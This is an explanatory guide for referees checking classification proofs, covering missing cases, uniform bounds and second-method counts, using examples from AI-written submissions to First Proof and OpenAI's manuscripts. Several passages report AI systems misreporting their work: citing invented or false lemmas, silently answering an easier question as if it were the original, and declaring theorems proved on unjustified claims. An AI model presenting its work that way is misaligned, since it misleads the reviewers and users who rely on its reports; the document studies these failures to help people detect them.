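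This family is less of an advance than it appears, although the referees considered it novel. The conjecture of Manickam, Miklós and Singhi has long been proved for k up to 3. Together with the boxes, this gives 2/n for every n from 8 upwards, as well as fractions such as 3/13, which A does not list. The system had found a colouring criterion equivalent to a case of the conjecture but did not identify it as such. A literature search for the conjecture by name would have led to Pokrovskiy's theorem and the whole interval up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

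B and C both give every p up to 1/3 as the answer, which the problem's contributors suspect is right. B also correctly rules out every other value except 1/2 and 1. Both proofs reduce the difficult range to two lemmas. One compares a weighted sum with sums of equally weighted variables, and the other estimates how often an equally weighted sum reaches its mean. The reduction in C is straightforward and appears correct, so the proof's correctness depends on the lemmas. Neither lemma appears in the sources cited for it.

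The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to B's comparison lemma. It doesn't disprove the final answer, but most of the range up to 1/3 is open again. For C, they noted that even a slightly weaker version of the comparison lemma, with "at least" in place of "more than", would imply a form of a conjecture by Csóka, which is probably at least as hard as the one by Manickam, Miklós and Singhi. C therefore gives a single citation where it would need to solve an open research problem.

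D proves the inequality for 1/k by the argument of Alon and his co-authors, without citing them, and conjectures that 0 and these fractions are the only values that work. The calculation for 2/7 above refutes this conjecture, and so does Pokrovskiy's theorem, since the interval it covers contains irrational numbers. The conjecture may come from extrapolating from the cases that were easy to prove, which is a risk in any classification where the known examples follow a simple pattern.

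### Why the partial answer passed

A leaves most of the values between 0 and 1/3 undecided, while B and C decide all of them. But A does much better on the more important test, which is whether each statement has a proof. A referee without the human solution might well have preferred B or C, because they look like complete answers.

First Proof asked its referees to treat an error or gap as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to repair it and would not need to see the repair. The weaknesses noted in A were missing citations and the missing link to the known conjecture, and an expert could supply both. B's lemma is false, so no expert could supply a reference for it. Repairing C along the same lines would mean settling an open conjecture.

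D is less clear-cut. Its theorem about 1/k is correct, which would normally earn at least minor revisions, but the editors' summary mentions only that the proof copies a known argument and that the conjecture is wrong. The most likely explanation is that the referees did not accept a known special case and a false answer to the general question as a solution.

It is fair to object that A did not solve the problem either, since "For which values of the probability p is it true" is a request for the complete list. The contributors had recorded in advance that they could only prove the range up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and that proving the inequality for all p up to 1/3 might be about as hard as settling a conjecture that has resisted serious attempts for almost 40 years. First Proof had asked contributors for a complete proof, and they supplied one, but only for part of the answer.

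The prompt given to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which OpenAI wrote and used for all ten problems, included the words "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". For this problem, no known proof could have satisfied that instruction. It may have encouraged the model to cover the gap with an invented lemma, but one run is not enough to show that it did, and the UCLA harness produced the same kind of overclaim.

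So A deserved to pass as a set of correct theorems, but not as a classification. A referee could make this distinction clear by asking for a main theorem such as: "The inequality fails for every p strictly between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It holds for p = 0, for p = 1/k with k ≥ 1, and for p = 2/k with k ≥ 6. We do not settle the remaining values below 1/3." If an author objects to the last sentence, the manuscript probably contains an overclaim.

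### When the proof answers a different question

B and C at least addressed the right question. A manuscript can also give a complete and correct proof of a different statement. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) uses the term "silent problem reformulation" for cases where a model solves a related but easier problem and presents the result as a solution to the original.

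The main example is question 3 of the February batch, by Lauren Williams. It concerns Markov chains, random processes that jump between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here the states are the different orderings of a list of numbers. A distribution over the states is stationary if the jumps leave it unchanged. Williams specified a target distribution as a ratio of two polynomials from a family called interpolation polynomials. She asked whether there is a "nontrivial" Markov chain with this stationary distribution, and defined "nontrivial" to mean that the jump probabilities should not be described using the polynomials in the target.

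Without that condition, the question is easy. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics, builds a Markov chain that preserves any given target distribution. Suppose there are two states with target probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Let the chain always jump from the second state to the first, and jump from the first to the second with probability 1/2, the ratio of the two target probabilities. Each step moves a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 from the first state to the second and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 back, so the distribution stays the same. The construction works for every distribution, so it gives no information about this one.

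Williams reported in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) that the best answers in the organisers' own tests used this algorithm. Some models replaced the forbidden polynomials with an equivalent formula. A search for the forbidden symbols would have found nothing, but the chain was just as trivial. A referee can test for this by replacing the special object in the theorem with an arbitrary one. If the proof still works, the author has probably lost a condition.

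Another common response was to drop the word "interpolation" and answer the question for the ordinary versions of the polynomials, for which Ayyer, Martin and Williams had already published a suitable Markov chain. In this field's notation, the two kinds of polynomial can differ by a single asterisk. Every step of such an answer may be right, and its references may be real and relevant, so a reviewer can find the fault only by comparing the answer with the original question.

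The model can also substitute an easier problem by changing the order of the quantifiers. In question 2 of the same batch, Paul Nelson asked for a single function W that works for every representation π of a certain kind. In some attempts the model built a different W for each π, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. Only some of these attempts included a note that the model had solved a weaker problem.

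The question in June's problem 5 was whether a random process has *at most one* invariant measure, a distribution that stays the same as time passes. The UCLA harness and Momus each proved instead that there is *at least one*, which was already known. Proving that one exists does not rule out a second, just as a list of five solids does not rule out a sixth. Both systems acknowledged that the uniqueness proof was incomplete, so the referees could see at once what was missing.

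Such an admission makes a substitution far less harmful. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro did better still on question 6 of the February batch, where Daniel Spielman asked whether a certain positive constant exists for all graphs. The model wrote that it could not answer this and instead proved that the constant, if it exists, is at most 1/2, which it presented as an answer to a different question.

A manuscript can contain parts of a correct proof and still address the wrong question. The UCLA solution to June's problem 4 proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. It also contained an estimate used in the human solution, but a referee noted that the text "doesn't use it to prove anything". A reader who recognised the estimate and skipped the last line could easily have thought the proof was on track.

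Software that reads only the proof has little chance of catching such a substitution. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built one tool that looks up citations and another that flags unsupported claims. Both tools receive the text of the proof but not the question it was supposed to answer, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee say that neither detects silent reformulation. Their experiment used only eight proofs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of them for question 3, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how often models change the question.

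## Checking that no case is missing

A completeness proof usually has three stages. The author reduces all possible objects to finitely many cases, then either rules out each case or produces the objects in it, and finally removes duplicates. Even when every case is handled correctly, the proof is incomplete if the cases do not cover every possible object.

A small example is the question of which regular polygons can tile the plane, if all the tiles have the same size. Each angle of a regular polygon with n sides is 180° − 360°/n. If k corners fill the space around a point, then k(180° − 360°/n) = 360°, which simplifies to

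(n − 2)(k − 2) = 4.

If k regular n-sided polygons meet corner to corner at every vertex of a tiling, then (n − 2)(k − 2) = 4. Since 4 is 1 × 4, 2 × 2 or 4 × 1, n must be 3, 4 or 6. Equilateral triangles, squares and regular hexagons do tile the plane, so the list looks complete.

But the proof has missed the case where, as in a brick wall, corners touch the middle of another tile's side. The corners there fill only 180°, so the equation becomes k(n − 2) = n, which has the solutions n = 3 and n = 4. No new polygon appears, so the list of polygons is still right, and the author can add the missing case in two lines. A theorem claiming exactly three *tilings* would be false, though, because rows of squares can slide past one another by any amount.

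The same structure appears in much larger proofs. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives the example of the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Appel and Haken used a computer to check the cases in 1976, but they relied on a human argument to reduce all maps to those cases. Even a flawless check by the computer could not show that the reduction was right.

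### Two classifications that experts thought complete

Many irregular convex pentagons tile the plane, including any with two parallel sides, but regular pentagons do not. Karl Reinhardt described five types in 1918, each defined by conditions on the sides and angles. In 1968 Richard Kershner added three more and claimed that the list of eight was complete. His article left out the proof, which was too long to print.

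Martin Gardner wrote about the result in *Scientific American* in 1975, and a reader, Richard James, sent him a ninth type. Marjorie Rice, an amateur who had studied mathematics only in high school, then found four more. Rolf Stein found another in 1985, and Casey Mann, Jennifer McLoud-Mann and David Von Derau used a computer to find the fifteenth in 2015.

In James's tiling, which Kershner's list of eight missed, some corners touch the middle of a neighbour's side, as in a brick wall. The list was incomplete even for tilings in which the pentagons meet edge to edge, because it also missed one of Rice's.

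The fifteenth type is a single shape with angles of 60°, 90°, 105°, 135° and 150°. None of these angles can vary, so nobody could have reached it by gradually adjusting a known type. The search that found it covered only tilings built from small repeating blocks, so it could not rule out a sixteenth. In 2017 Michaël Rao announced a computer-assisted proof that there is none. He first showed that the angles of any convex pentagon that tiles the plane must satisfy one of 371 sets of conditions, then had a computer search each set exhaustively. Thomas Hales, an expert on computer-assisted proofs in geometry, independently reproduced part of the work.

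The classification of the finite simple groups also had a gap. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the part on "quasithin" groups (groups that are small in a technical sense) relied on an unpublished, unfinished manuscript of about 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap, without finding a new simple group, in two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages, published in 2004.

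The list of pentagons was wrong, while the list of simple groups was right but lacked a complete proof for two decades. A gap alone does not show whether the list is wrong. A referee who finds one should report that the case is unproved, and call the theorem false only with a counterexample. In both examples, the experts who accepted the claim had not read a complete published proof. A referee is in the same position when an AI-written manuscript has "the remaining cases are similar" in place of a proof of those cases.

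### How cases get lost

The simplest fault is a split that does not cover every case. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), which categorizes the errors in AI-written proofs, gives the example of dividing functions into "always positive", "always zero" and "always negative". This split misses f(x) = x, which changes sign, but the gap is easy to overlook because every *number* is positive, zero or negative. The same category of error includes overlapping cases, although overlap does not make a split incomplete and matters only if the theorem also counts the objects. A split into "has property P" and "does not have property P" always covers every case. Any other split needs an argument that it does, which authors often leave out.

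An unstated hypothesis can also remove cases. For example, a finite *connected* network in which every point has exactly two neighbours is a single closed loop. The usual proof starts at one point and walks along the edges until it returns. If the proof assumes the network is connected without stating it, it misses cases such as two separate triangles, because the walk never reaches the second triangle.

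"Characteristic not 2" is a common hypothesis in algebra that is easy to forget. It excludes number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Under this hypothesis, a standard theorem says that a suitable change of coordinates turns any symmetric product of vectors into a diagonal one, which has no mixed terms. If 1 + 1 = 0, the theorem fails for the product x₁y₂ + x₂y₁. The product of a vector with itself is then 2x₁x₂ = 0, so a diagonal form would have only zeros on its diagonal and would be zero everywhere. But the product of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1. A classification that relies on the theorem when 1 + 1 = 0 therefore misses this product.

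In other cases the hidden hypothesis is that the object is of a familiar kind. Liu describes a problem about all matroids, including those that are not "realizable", meaning they do not come from vectors. Three runs of an AI harness called Rethlas produced proof drafts, and its own verifier rejected them all. In the logs, the system confused several related notions, including realizable matroids. Peter Nelson proved in 2018 that almost all matroids are not realizable, so an argument that works only for realizable ones would miss almost every case.

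In a proof, "without loss of generality" is a claim that every case can be turned into the one under discussion. Suppose an author studying the expression (a − b)(b − c)(c − a) assumes without loss of generality that a ≥ b ≥ c. The first two factors are then at least zero and the last is at most zero, so the author concludes that the expression is never positive. But it equals 2 at a = 1, b = 2, c = 3. Cyclically permuting a, b and c leaves the expression unchanged, but swapping two of them changes its sign. The author may therefore assume that a is the largest, but must still treat both b ≥ c and c ≥ b. To check such a step, a referee should write down the intended transformation and confirm that it preserves both the hypotheses and the conclusion.

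A diagram can have the same effect, because it shows only one arrangement of the points. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked AI models to write new proofs of all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. An AI judge sorted the proofs, and a separate audit looked for geometric contradictions, such as inconsistent positions of points. Over three runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the two checks flagged 29 proofs as faulty. The audit caught 11 of these after the judge had classed them as valid. A reader who pictures only the proof's own diagram can miss the same errors.

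A search can also stop too early. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found that 42 is a sum of three cubes, if negative numbers are allowed. The numbers they cubed have 17 digits, so a search that stopped at 16 digits would have left 42 off a list of such sums. A finite search therefore shows that a list is complete only if there is a proof that the search range is large enough to include every case.

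Finally, the proof may use a different definition of "the same" than the theorem does. There are two ways to number a die so that opposite faces add up to 7, but only one if mirror images count as the same, so a manuscript that mixes the two conventions will give a wrong count. A proof can also lose an object if it removes duplicates using a test that gives the same result for some different objects.

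### Trying to break the list

Several tests need only the theorem's statement. A referee should begin by trying to build an object that is not on the list, because one such object refutes the claim. Combining listed objects often helps, for instance by placing two side by side, as with the two triangles. If the list follows a simple pattern, the referee should test values just outside the pattern. The fraction 2/7, which refuted the Momus harness's list in June's problem 3, is such a value.

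AI systems can help with this search. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) describes them as strikingly successful at constructing counterexamples.

The referee still has to confirm that a proposed counterexample satisfies every hypothesis. A footnote in the same paper reports an allegation that an AI disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes about infinite groups is invalid because it uses a kind of group that the conjecture excludes, without stating this. But Liu lists a disproof of this conjecture among ten OpenAI results with Lean certificates, so the allegation may be mistaken or concern another proof.

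A valid counterexample may also show only that the author forgot to state a hypothesis that specialists take for granted. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested language models on randomly chosen conjectures from research papers, and AI reviewers judged that some of the counterexamples exploited imprecise wording. One review described a counterexample as "exploitation of a missing projectivity/properness hypothesis". The author can then usually save the theorem by adding the hypothesis, but the referee should check that the abstract changes too.

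Not finding a counterexample is only weak evidence that no case is missing. James found his pentagon seven years after Kershner's claim, but soon after reading Gardner's column.

The next cases to test are the extremes, such as zero, one, the empty set, equal values, and both ends of every range. These are where a general argument is most likely to divide by zero or choose an element that doesn't exist. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests for writing and checking proofs, includes a typical example. A distribution function gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x, and it may jump at some values of x. A standard limit theorem applies only where there is no jump, but an AI-written proof applied it at z − δ and z + δ without checking for jumps there. This gap is usually easy to repair, because a distribution function has so few jumps that a slight change to δ can always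 avoid them.

Some developers now ask the models to run such tests themselves. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), about training Nvidia's Nemotron models for olympiad problems, includes a prompt that tells the model to try to refute its own answer. For classification problems, the model must prove "the impossibility/no-extra-cases side" as well as showing that the listed cases work, and it must end with a short list of the checks it made. A referee who finds such a list in a manuscript should treat it as a set of claims by the author. The list is most useful for finding cases the author didn't check, so the referee should write down the extreme cases before reading it and then see which ones are missing.

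Small cases are worth listing independently, with a program that does not use the manuscript's reduction, because a program that used it would repeat any mistake in it. The list also has to go far enough. For example, a manuscript might claim that every network in which each point has two neighbours is a single loop. A full search on three, four and five points finds only single loops. The first counterexample, two separate triangles, has six points, so a referee who stopped at five would wrongly accept the claim.

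An AI system can also attempt the classification again without seeing the manuscript. Li and colleagues' three Opus runs on Euclid's propositions offer some support for this. After experts had reviewed the flagged proofs, 26 were still classed as faulty, but no proposition failed in all three runs and only four failed in two. Comparing independent attempts would therefore have given a warning about each of these failures. However, Euclid's propositions are short and famous, and attempts at a research problem could easily share a mistake. The errors also clustered in the harder propositions. Human proofs of the propositions with faulty AI proofs averaged 755 words, compared with 314 across the whole book.

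The referee can also compare the classification with published tables, after checking which objects each table counts as the same. Tables can be wrong too. For about 75 years, knot tables listed two drawings with ten crossings as different knots, until Kenneth Perko published a proof in 1974 that they show the same knot. Before then, a correct classification would have given 165 knots with ten crossings instead of the accepted 166.

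### Counting by a second method

The strongest of these tests is to compute a total without using the list, then check whether the list adds up to it. For example, a network on three points named A, B and C has three possible edges, each either present or absent, so there are 2³ = 8 networks. If the names don't matter, there are only four, with zero, one, two and three edges.

A reviewer can check the four networks against the eight named ones by counting each network's symmetries, the ways to rearrange its points that leave its edges in place. The four networks have 6, 2, 2 and 6 symmetries. Three points can be rearranged in six ways, so a network with s symmetries accounts for 6/s named networks. The total is 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8, which matches. Someone who forgot the network with two edges would get only 5.

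The same idea works for much harder classifications. A lattice is a regular grid of points in space, one of which is the origin. It is even if the squared distance from the origin to every grid point is an even whole number, and unimodular if there is on average one grid point per unit of volume. Lattices with both properties exist only in dimensions divisible by 8. Two such lattices count as the same if a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. A lattice L has |Aut(L)| symmetries, which are the rotations and reflections about the origin that map L to itself.

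The Smith–Minkowski–Siegel mass formula gives the sum of 1/|Aut(L)| over all even unimodular lattices L in a given dimension, counted up to isomorphism, without finding them first. In dimension 8 the sum is 1/696,729,600. The lattice E8 has exactly 696,729,600 symmetries, so it accounts for the whole sum and there can be no other.

In dimension 16 the formula is a product of Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears throughout number theory:

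(|B₈|/16) × (|B₂|/4) × (|B₄|/8) × (|B₆|/12) × (|B₈|/16) × (|B₁₀|/20) × (|B₁₂|/24) × (|B₁₄|/28).

The sizes of the Bernoulli numbers from B₂ to B₁₄, taking only the even positions, are 1/6, 1/30, 1/42, 1/30, 5/66, 691/2730 and 7/6. Substituting them gives

1/480 × 1/24 × 1/240 × 1/504 × 1/480 × 1/264 × 691/65,520 × 1/24 = 691/277,667,181,515,243,520,000,

or about 2.489 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Now suppose a manuscript claims that the only even unimodular lattice in dimension 16 is E8 ⊕ E8, two copies of E8 at right angles. Each copy has 696,729,600 symmetries, and the two copies can also change places. The lattice therefore has 2 × 696,729,600² = 970,864,271,032,320,000 symmetries and contributes about 1.030 × 10⁻¹⁸. The sum falls short by about 1.459 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the list must be incomplete.

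The missing lattice is D16+. Its points have 16 coordinates with an even sum, and the coordinates are either all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers. Its only symmetries are the 16! reorderings of the coordinates, the 2¹⁵ ways to change an even number of signs, and combinations of the two. Changing just one sign can make the sum odd.

| Lattice | Number of symmetries | Contribution | Share of the total |
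|---|---|---|---|
| E8 ⊕ E8 | 970,864,271,032,320,000 | 1.030 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 286/691 |
| D16+ | 685,597,979,049,984,000 | 1.459 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 405/691 |

Since 286 + 405 = 691, the list is complete. This conclusion depends on the two lattices being different and on their symmetries being counted correctly, and the referee has to check each separately. If an author overlooked some symmetries of a lattice, that lattice's contribution would look too large and could hide a missing lattice.

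An author could easily lose one of these two lattices when removing duplicates. Each has 480 points at the smallest distance from the origin, and the two have the same number of points at every other distance. A program that compared lattices only by these numbers would count them as one, and the mass formula would then reveal the loss.

The comparison has to use exact fractions. In dimension 24 there are 24 even unimodular lattices, and the sum is about 7.937 × 10⁻¹⁵. One of them, the Leech lattice, has so many symmetries that it contributes only about 0.00012 × 10⁻¹⁵, so a referee who rounds the sum to four digits would not notice if it were missing. It is also the lattice a proof is most likely to miss, because it is the only one of the 24 with no points at squared distance 2 from the origin, and a proof that begins by choosing such a point leaves it out.

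A shortfall gives the total contribution of the missing lattices, but not their number. Reversing every direction maps any lattice to itself, so each lattice has at least two symmetries and contributes at most 1/2. In dimension 32 the sum is about 40 million, so there are more than 80 million lattices. A referee could therefore tell, without reading the proof, that a manuscript with a short list for dimension 32 is wrong.

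### Missing cases in AI-written proofs

Submission 6D, Momus's answer to June's problem 6, shows how an AI-written proof can skip the case that matters. The problem is about a tree, a network without loops, whose points have whole-number weights. The product of a point with itself is its weight, the product of two neighbours is −1, and the product of any other two points is 0. These rules extend to combinations (sums and differences of points), and the product of any nonzero combination with itself is positive. Exactly one point has a weight smaller than its number of neighbours. The task is to prove that some point u is irreducible, meaning it is not a sum a + b of nonzero combinations with a·b ≥ 0.

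The summary that Abouzaid and colleagues published does not identify the easy case that Momus solved, but some cases of this problem are very easy. Suppose a point u has weight 1 and u = a + b, where a and b are nonzero and a·b ≥ 0. Then 1 = a·a + b·b + 2(a·b) ≥ 1 + 1, which is a contradiction, so u is irreducible. This one-line argument does not cover trees without a point of weight 1. The smallest such tree that meets the conditions has four points of weight 2, one of which is joined to the other three. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, who contributed the problem, estimate that their solution took four to five months of work.

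Momus divided the proof into cases, solved an easy one, and made no progress on the main difficulty. At the end it declared the theorem proved on the basis of an unjustified claim. All three referees recommended rejection. They found no mathematical errors before that claim, so a line-by-line check would have found nothing wrong until the last step. A better approach is to list the cases first and note the page where the proof of each one is finished. The referee can then spot the missing case before checking any details. Two AI systems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, proved the theorem in full.

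Missing cases seem to be a minority of the errors in AI-written proofs, at least in contest mathematics. *ComBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems in combinatorics, gives one main reason for each of 2,945 answers that did not receive full marks. The main reason was an incomplete case analysis for 114 of them, or 3.9%, and a missing central idea for 41.2%. The share of proofs with missing cases could be higher, because a proof with a more serious fault appears only under that fault. The share could also be quite different for research-level classifications, since they often have many more cases than a contest problem.

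OpenAI's corrections to its October release could provide examples from research mathematics, but published accounts of them do not describe a missing case. The company withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the sign error invalidated an argument in one withdrawn manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the revisions as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an updated citation.

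"Clearer hypotheses" could mean better wording, or that the original theorem covered objects for which the proof failed. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI keeps earlier versions public, so a referee can find out by comparing them. If the new version adds a condition, the referee should look for an object that satisfies the old hypotheses but not the new ones. Any such object is a case the original proof did not cover.

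## Checking bounds that must hold for every object

A bound can reduce infinitely many objects to a finite list of cases only if it is the same for all of them. Suppose an author needs a whole number n for which xⁿ is below 0.01, where x can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. A suitable n exists for each x, because the powers of x shrink towards zero. But the smallest such n grows as x approaches 1:

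| x | Smallest n with xⁿ below 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 |

No single n works for every x. For example, n = 459 is enough at x = 0.99, but 0.999⁴⁵⁹ is about 0.63.

The error occurs when the author chooses n for one x and, pages later, lets x vary but keeps n fixed. This is harmless if the theorem only concerns x up to 0.99, because n = 459 works for that whole range. Otherwise, the values between 0.99 and 1 need another argument.

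### Writing down what each constant depends on

The simplest check is to write after each constant, in brackets, everything it depends on, so that n becomes n(x). If x is still in the brackets when the author claims a result for all x at once, the bound is not uniform. Phrases such as "let C be the largest of these constants" also need checking, because a largest constant is guaranteed only when the list is finite. The list 7, 44, 459, 4,603, …, for example, has no largest member.

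O-notation makes this harder to see because it leaves the constant out. "O(1/n)" means a quantity of size at most C/n for some constant C. For each fixed k, the fraction k/n is O(1/n), with C = k. The sum of k/n for k from 1 to n is (n + 1)/2, but an author might reason that n terms of size O(1/n) add up to O(1), meaning that the total stays below some fixed number. A similar mistake in an induction "proves" that the powers of two are bounded, because 2¹ is O(1) and doubling an O(1) quantity gives another O(1) quantity. The hidden constant doubles at every step. A referee should therefore replace O by an explicit C wherever the number of terms or steps can grow.

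In long proofs, authors often choose several small or large parameters one after another, and each may depend only on earlier ones. Suppose an author first chooses a small number δ and then a whole number N above 1/δ. If a later lemma needs δ to be below 1/N², no choice satisfies both conditions. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of the ten proofs that OpenAI announced on 1 August. One reviewer, who found no substantive error, stressed that the hierarchy of such parameters matters in the proof about non-sofic groups (infinite groups that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense). That proof has several nested layers of o(N) terms, errors that become negligible compared with N as N grows.

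A formula that looks constant can also contain a quantity that varies. The trapezoidal rule, which replaces a curve by a straight line, estimates the area under x⁴ between 0 and 1 as 1/2. The true area is 1/5, so the error is 0.3. The usual formula for the error is one twelfth of the second derivative at some unknown point of the interval, and here the second derivative is 12x², which rises from 0 to 12. Using its largest value, 12, gives a correct bound of 1, but using its value at the midpoint, 3, gives 0.25, which is less than the actual error.

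Testing a single case can miss an error in a formula with a parameter. In *The AI Research Assistant*, Bui-Thanh (2026) describes asking an AI system for a general formula for integrating by parts n times. The answer omitted the factorials from some denominators. At n = 1 the only missing factorial is 1! = 1, so testing that case would not have revealed the mistake. At n = 2 a factor of 2 is missing, and at n = 10 the largest missing factor is 10! = 3,628,800. A referee should test at least two or three values of the parameter.

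Sometimes a proof establishes the bound only for special objects. A Latin square is an n-by-n grid in which each of n symbols appears once in every row and column. *Agentic Neurosymbolic Collaboration for Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 claimed a bound for all Latin squares, but its proof used properties of circulant squares, in which each row is the previous one with every entry raised by 1 (and the highest symbol followed by the lowest). Of the 161,280 Latin squares of size 5, only 120 have this form. The researchers consulted four language models, one of which spotted the problem, and then found a proof of the same bound that did not use the circulant structure.

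### Compactness and exchanged limits

Many authors obtain a uniform bound from compactness. A family is compact if every sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member of the family. A continuous quantity on a compact family has a largest value, so a bound for each object gives one bound for all.

The argument fails if the family is missing some of its limits. Take all triangles whose longest side is 1, and divide that side by the triangle's height above it. The ratio is finite for every triangle, but fixing the longest side doesn't bound it. A height of 0.001 gives a ratio of 1,000, and flatter triangles give larger ratios. As the height shrinks to 0, the triangles approach a line segment, which isn't a triangle. If every angle must be at least 10°, the family becomes compact and the ratio never exceeds about 11.3.

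A quantity that is not continuous can be unbounded even on a compact family. For example, let f(x) = 1/x for x > 0, and f(0) = 0. The interval [0, 1] is compact and f is finite at every point of it, but f has no upper bound near 0, where it is discontinuous. When an author writes "by compactness", the referee should ask what the limits of the family are, whether they all belong to it, and whether the quantity changes continuously as objects approach them. Sienicki and Sienicki note that reviewers of another OpenAI proof, about error-correcting codes and packings, found no error but singled out its compactness arguments for further checking by specialists.

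Exchanging two limits leads to the same difficulty. For x between 0 and 1, the limit of xⁿ is 0 if n grows first and x then moves towards 1, but it is 1 if x moves towards 1 first and n then grows. An integral is also a limit, so the same thing can happen when a limit is moved inside one. The function nxⁿ⁻¹ tends to 0 at every x between 0 and 1, but the area under it is exactly 1 for every n, so moving the limit inside the integral would give 1 = 0. The usual theorem that permits the exchange requires one function, with finite area under it, that lies above all the functions in the sequence, which is another uniform bound the proof must establish.

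A referee may be unable to tell whether such a bound exists. Sienicki and Sienicki describe two reviews of OpenAI's proof of an inequality conjectured by Ehrhart, which limits the volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. Neither reviewer confirmed an error. One recommended minor revision and the other major revision, partly because the proof was too compressed to verify its uniform approximations and a passage to a limit. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as incomplete verification, because readers cannot check these steps but nobody has shown that they fail.

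### Joining "large enough" to a computer check

Many proofs work for all n above some threshold, and a computer checks the smaller values. The proof is complete only if the computer's range reaches the threshold. A long run of successes cannot replace the unchecked cases. Euler's formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681 = 41².

Harald Helfgott's proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, announced in 2013, joins the two parts correctly. The conjecture is that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. Ivan Vinogradov proved it in 1937 for all sufficiently large odd numbers, but without giving a value for "sufficiently large". A later threshold had more than six million digits, and by 2002 other mathematicians had reduced it to about 10¹³⁴⁶, still far too large for a computer to check every odd number below it. Helfgott lowered it to 10²⁷.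 He and David Platt checked every odd number up to 8.875 × 10³⁰, almost 9,000 times as far as necessary.

Helfgott and Platt avoided testing each odd number individually by using earlier computations, which had shown that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸ is a sum of two primes. They built a ladder of primes with gaps small enough that, from any odd number in their range, they could subtract a prime on the ladder and leave an even number covered by those computations. That even number is a sum of two primes, so the odd number is a sum of three. Without the ladder, the earlier computations would have settled odd numbers only up to about 4 × 10¹⁸, leaving those from there to 10²⁷ unchecked.

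A referee should also check that the theoretical and computational parts measure the same quantity. If the theoretical part applies only when the natural logarithm of n is at least 63, the computer has to check n up to about 2 × 10²⁷, not just up to 63.

In a classification, the bound may limit how complicated the objects can be. Hakimoglu-Brown (2026), in *A complete symmetric rank-two modularity classification*, claims a complete list of certain infinite series, called Nahm sums, that have a strong symmetry property called modularity. A 2-by-2 matrix and a few shifts determine each series and two associated numbers, x and y, between 0 and 1. The "joint degree" of x and y measures how complicated they are. It is 1 if both are fractions and 2 if the pair needs one square root. Knowing that every series has a finite degree wouldn't limit the search, so the proof first bounds the degree by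 24 for all modular series at once. It then lowers the bound to 4, and only then derives the further limits that make the enumeration finite.

The step from 24 to 4 splits the degree into a sum of contributions. The preprint notes that bounding one of them would not be enough, so a referee has to check how many there are as well as their sizes. No bound below 4 can be right, because the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1) gives an x of degree 4. Its equations are 1 − x = x⁴y and 1 − y = xy, which hold for y = 1/(1 + x) if x⁴ + x² = 1. This gives x ≈ 0.786 and y ≈ 0.560.

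### The class number one problem

Euler's formula has its long run of primes because of the number 163 = 4 × 41 − 1, the largest entry in a classification of certain number systems with unique factorisation into primes. Not every number system has this property. In the system built from √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class number of a system measures how far it is from unique factorisation, and equals 1 exactly when factorisation is unique. Gauss knew nine values of d for which the system built from √−d has class number 1: 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. The class number one problem is whether there are any others.

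In 1934 Hans Heilbronn completed a proof that the class number grows without limit as d grows, so only finitely many d can have class number 1. The proof has two cases, depending on whether the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of certain functions, is true. If it is true, an earlier theorem gives a computable rate of growth. If it is false, a counterexample forces the class numbers to grow, but at a rate that depends on where the counterexample lies. Nobody knew which case held or where a counterexample might be, so the proof gave no value of d at which a search could stop.

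Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved in the same year that at most one more value of d could exist, but computation could not rule it out. Derrick Lehmer had already shown that a tenth d would have to exceed 5 billion, and in 1966 Harold Stark raised this bound to a number with more than nine million digits.

Kurt Heegner, a private scholar in Berlin, published a proof in 1952 that avoided the need for a search limit. He showed that every suitable d other than 1, 2 and 7 leads to a whole-number solution of

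y² = 2x(x³ + 1).

This equation has exactly six such solutions, with (x, y) equal to (0, 0), (−1, 0), (1, ±2) and (2, ±6). They correspond to the six remaining values of d. Experts thought Heegner's proof had a serious gap and largely ignored it. Alan Baker and Stark published accepted proofs in 1966 and 1967, and Stark later showed that the gap was minor. Baker's quite different method gave a computable upper limit for any tenth d, which made a finite check possible.

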